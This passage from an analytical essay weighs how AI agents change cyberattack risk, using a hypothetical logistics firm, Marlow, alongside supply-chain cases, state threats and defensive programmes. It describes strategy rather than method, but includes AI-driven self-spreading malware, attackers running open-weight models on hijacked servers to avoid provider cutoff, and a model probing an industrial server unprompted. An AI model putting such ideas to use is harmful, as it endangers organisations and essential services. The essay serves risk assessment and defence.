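Many of the extra attacks that AI makes possible may be on targets too small to produce a catastrophe. Maillart and Sornette found that the size of an organisation's largest breaches rises faster than its number of employees, roughly as that number to the power 1.3. A company with 40,000 employees, 100 times as many as Marlow, could therefore have a worst breach about 400 times as large.

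Cheaper attacks also draw criminals towards small companies, as Anthropic's reasoning about costs implies. Suppose there are 10,000 intrusions a year, 1,000 of them at organisations big enough to lose $1 billion. If AI raises the total to 100,000 but every extra victim is as small as Marlow, the chance of a billion-dollar loss does not change. If large organisations remain a tenth of the victims, the chance rises about tenfold.

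The FortiGate attacker gave up on well-defended networks and looked for easier ones, while Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda used the same kind of automation against governments, banks and defence companies. So the increase in attacks by criminals probably adds less to the risk of catastrophe than its size suggests, but the increase in attacks by states may add more.

Maillart and Sornette also inferred that an attacker who is already inside an organisation needs about as much effort to take many records as to take a few. If so, the severity of a data theft depends mostly on whose systems the attacker gets into. An AI agent could make an intruder more skilful inside Marlow, but the intruder still couldn't take the records of more customers than Marlow has.

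A company's number of employees is a poor guide to the damage an attack on it could cause if it serves many other companies. An IT contractor with 30 staff might manage the computers of 5,000 businesses. If an attacker disabled all of them through the contractor's software and each business lost $200,000, one intrusion would cause $1 billion in damage. A calculation that treated the 5,000 losses as independent would make this outcome look practically impossible.

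NotPetya spread through a supplier, and suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used suppliers to steal many companies' data. The affiliates had a financial reason to do this. According to Anthropic, attackers of this kind can threaten to leak a software provider's customers' data as well as its own unless it pays. Some criminals who use AI are therefore drawn to the companies where a single intrusion can do the most harm, even if they only want to steal.

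Suppliers can also contain an attack more quickly than their customers could. If the contractor fixes the flaw in its own software, it protects all 5,000 businesses at once, and none of them has to install anything. A shared supplier therefore makes the worst case worse but may make it less likely, provided its security is better than its customers' would have been. Marlow could not easily tell whether this was true of its contractor.

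Malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer can spread even without a shared supplier. Older programs of this type used methods their programmers had chosen in advance, and stopped spreading where those methods failed. An AI agent could examine each new network and try something else. But a provider could cut off a program that depended on its model, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX, and a capable open-weight model needs more computing power than most office computers have. An attacker might avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on a few hijacked servers.

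An attacker can also lose control of a program that spreads itself, as NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine showed. The damage from such an attack depends partly on how connected the victims are, not just on what the attacker intended.

### Motives, retaliation and industrial knowledge

Most attackers have good reasons not to cause a catastrophe. Criminals need victims who can still pay, and police pursue the largest attacks hardest. Maillart and Sornette noted in 2008 that attacks meant to disrupt networks on a large scale had largely given way to quiet theft, which suggests that hackers had long been choosing profit over disruption. The NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally.

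But a criminal who wants the victim to stay in business need not care about the people who depend on it. A gang that locked Marlow's computers would lose nothing if supermarkets ran out of frozen food, and might welcome the pressure on Marlow to pay. Constantin reports that the NCSC was referring to a ransomware attack when it forecast that AI-powered malware would hit British infrastructure by 2028, so the agency doesn't expect the profit motive to keep criminals away from essential services.

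AI could also make accidents more common. Anthropic found that some operators gave an agent a general goal and did not understand the systems it was working in. A skilled intruder at Marlow might notice that the office server also controlled the freezers and leave it alone. A novice who told an agent to encrypt everything valuable might not learn about the freezers until the food had spoiled. This would still be misuse by a person, even though they did not intend the worst of the harm.

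Governments have more capable hackers than most gangs, and more to lose. A state that cut off another country's electricity could face sanctions, a similar attack on its own grid or a military response. Fear of retaliation is probably part of the reason states have done less damage than their access would allow. This deterrent works best when the victim can identify the attacker. AI may weaken it, because a sophisticated attack is no longer such clear evidence that a state was responsible.

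Fear of retaliation has not prevented every attempted attack, as Russia's failed attack on Poland's energy grid showed. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that Horne warned that Iran, China and Russia are increasingly targeting British infrastructure. Constantin writes that the NCSC considers it highly likely that China intends to use AI against critical infrastructure, and that Iran-linked groups have shown how hacking can cause indiscriminate disruption.

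A government may also want the ability to cause disruption long before it plans to use it. It could break into the networks of a rival's power companies in peacetime, do no damage and wait. If a war began, fear of retaliation would deter it much less. The lack of destructive attacks in peacetime is therefore weak evidence about what the same hackers would do in a war. A state that had used AI to get into more networks would also have more options if war came.

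Anyone who wants to do physical damage faces a different obstacle, because industrial equipment varies from site to site and many plants have safety devices and staff who can take manual control. An intruder who reached a chemical plant's control system would need to know which valve to open, when to open it and how to stop the safety system from closing it. Nobody managed anything similar in the cases investigated in detail.

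This obstacle may be shrinking. Anthropic argues that AI makes obscure configurations understandable, so organisations can no longer rely on their systems being too unusual for outsiders to understand. Claude identified an industrial server at Monterrey's water utility without being asked, and a newer model completed AISI's simulated industrial attack. Real plants are harder to attack than a simulation, but language models are good at reading manuals and interpreting unfamiliar systems.

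An attacker can also stop a factory without understanding its machines. Merck's production stopped after NotPetya, which spread through ordinary computers. If Marlow could not print delivery notes or tell which pallets were in which warehouse, its lorries could not leave, even if the freezers were still running. The need for industrial knowledge is a real barrier to causing explosions or poisoning water, but a much weaker barrier to causing large economic losses.

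A few people want destruction for its own sake or for a cause, and until recently few of them could have carried out a major intrusion. Suppose 1,000 people in the world would cut off a city's water if they could, and one in 1,000 of them has the skill, so only one person could do it. If AI gave the skill to one in 50, 20 people could do it, even though nobody's motives had changed. These numbers are invented, but they show why, once the skill is common, the restraint of nearly all attackers may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

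The closest case so far is the lone hacktivist who attacked European political organisations in 2026. Anthropic found that they had tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. The hacktivist used their access to expose people, and Anthropic reports no attempt to destroy the victims' systems. It is one case, but it shows that someone with a cause and no known organisation behind them can get the kind of access needed to destroy systems.

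### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes three uses: strengthening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. NCC Group thinks defenders have the better tools overall, because they can use the most capable models openly while attackers have to hide their activity. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first to try to create such an advantage. Stolen accounts and each new open-weight model reduce that advantage.

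The NCSC nevertheless expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), a blog post by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. According to Martin, Chismon reasons that AI agents do well on tasks with a clear signal of success, which attackers have because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal. If nobody breaks into Marlow this month, that may be because its new security settings worked or because nobody tried.

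Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, because a defending agent's wrong decision could shut down a system that the company needs, while an attacker loses little from a failed attack. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. The NCSC suggests judging automation by how far its effects reach, how serious, predictable and reversible they are, and how critical the system is. Under that test, a company could safely let AI summarise threat reports well before it let AI change a firewall.

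The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation by an American scientific advisory body, reaches a similar conclusion. It predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term because it lets them compress several stages of their work, while defenders still have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install updates carefully. It says AI could make defence fundamentally stronger in the longer term if governments and companies keep investing in it.

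Software updates show how both predictions could be right. In the earlier example, Marlow took 14 days to install a fix. Suppose the maker used to fix ten serious flaws a year, and human attackers needed ten days to exploit each one. Marlow was then exposed for four days per flaw, or 40 days in total. If AI helps the maker find and fix 60 flaws in a year, and attackers need only a day to exploit each one, the total rises to 780 days. Many of those days would overlap, leaving Marlow exposed to at least one flaw almost all the time. But once the maker had fixed most of the old flaws, later years could be safer than before.

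British officials expect a surge of this kind. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse warns that skilled people with AI tools are making it more likely that attackers will find and exploit flaws on a large scale. Martin reports that by September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC announced its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks two months later. This sequence fits the prediction, but the free attack frameworks that appeared in the same months could explain the rise just as well.

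Britain is also trying to speed up its defences. Martin's account of the NCSC's annual review describes Project DROMOS, which used AI to look for weaknesses in government networks. It began as a four-week trial and found "hundreds of potential security issues", some critical. The government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive agents, and £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws across critical infrastructure. In September Chismon warned organisations not to wait for agents to protect them, because the agents were not ready.

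The NCSC still believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own the systems and can change and monitor them. This is consistent with its view of the short term. Marlow could replace every old server and require a second login check, and no attacker could prevent it. But the agency adds that the advantage "is not a given", since Marlow has to pay for these changes first.

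The risk of catastrophe depends more on the slowest defenders than on the average one. A large cloud company may fix a flaw within hours, while a water utility with a 20-year-old control system may be unable to fix it at all. If AI improves the defences of most organisations but not those of a few essential ones, the number of intrusions could fall while the chance of a disaster rises.

### Extrapolating from three years

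Between 2024 and 2026, attackers went from asking chatbots for scripts to running systems that found and exploited flaws without human approval. This trend shows AI doing more of the work in an attack, but deaths and physical damage have shown no comparable rise. The trend alone is therefore not enough to predict a catastrophe within a few years, since a fully automated attack could still do no more than steal files.

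Earlier growth in cybercrime shows the risk of extending trends too confidently. Maillart and Sornette found that breaches increased faster than exponentially from 2000 until mid-2006 and then levelled off. Projecting the 2005 trend forward would have greatly overestimated the number of breaches by 2008. Attacks with AI could level off too if criminals run out of profitable victims or organisations fix their most obvious weaknesses.

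Three years without a catastrophe give just as little reason for reassurance. If the true chance of one were 20 per cent a year, there would still be about a 50 per cent chance of three years without one. Even at a rate of one catastrophe a year, that chance would be 5 per cent. Most of the three years also came before agents were common, so they provide very little evidence about the risk now that agents are.

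The risk could also rise for some time before anyone could measure it. NCC Group expected AI's effect to appear in incident data as faster and more competent attackers, but thought this might be hard to detect at first. The National Academies found no widely accepted way to measure AI's hacking abilities or track how they change.

Some forecasts are safer than others. Forecasting that attackers will use next year what models can do in tests today assumes only that they will keep adopting new tools, as they have done repeatedly. Forecasting a billion-dollar loss also requires assumptions about which organisations they will attack and how many others rely on those organisations. Forecasting mass deaths requires a motive that almost none of the known attackers have shown, and success against industrial systems that none of them is known to have achieved with AI. The evidence from 2024 to 2026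 supports the first forecast well and the second somewhat. For the third, it shows only that one obstacle, attackers' lack of skill, is shrinking.
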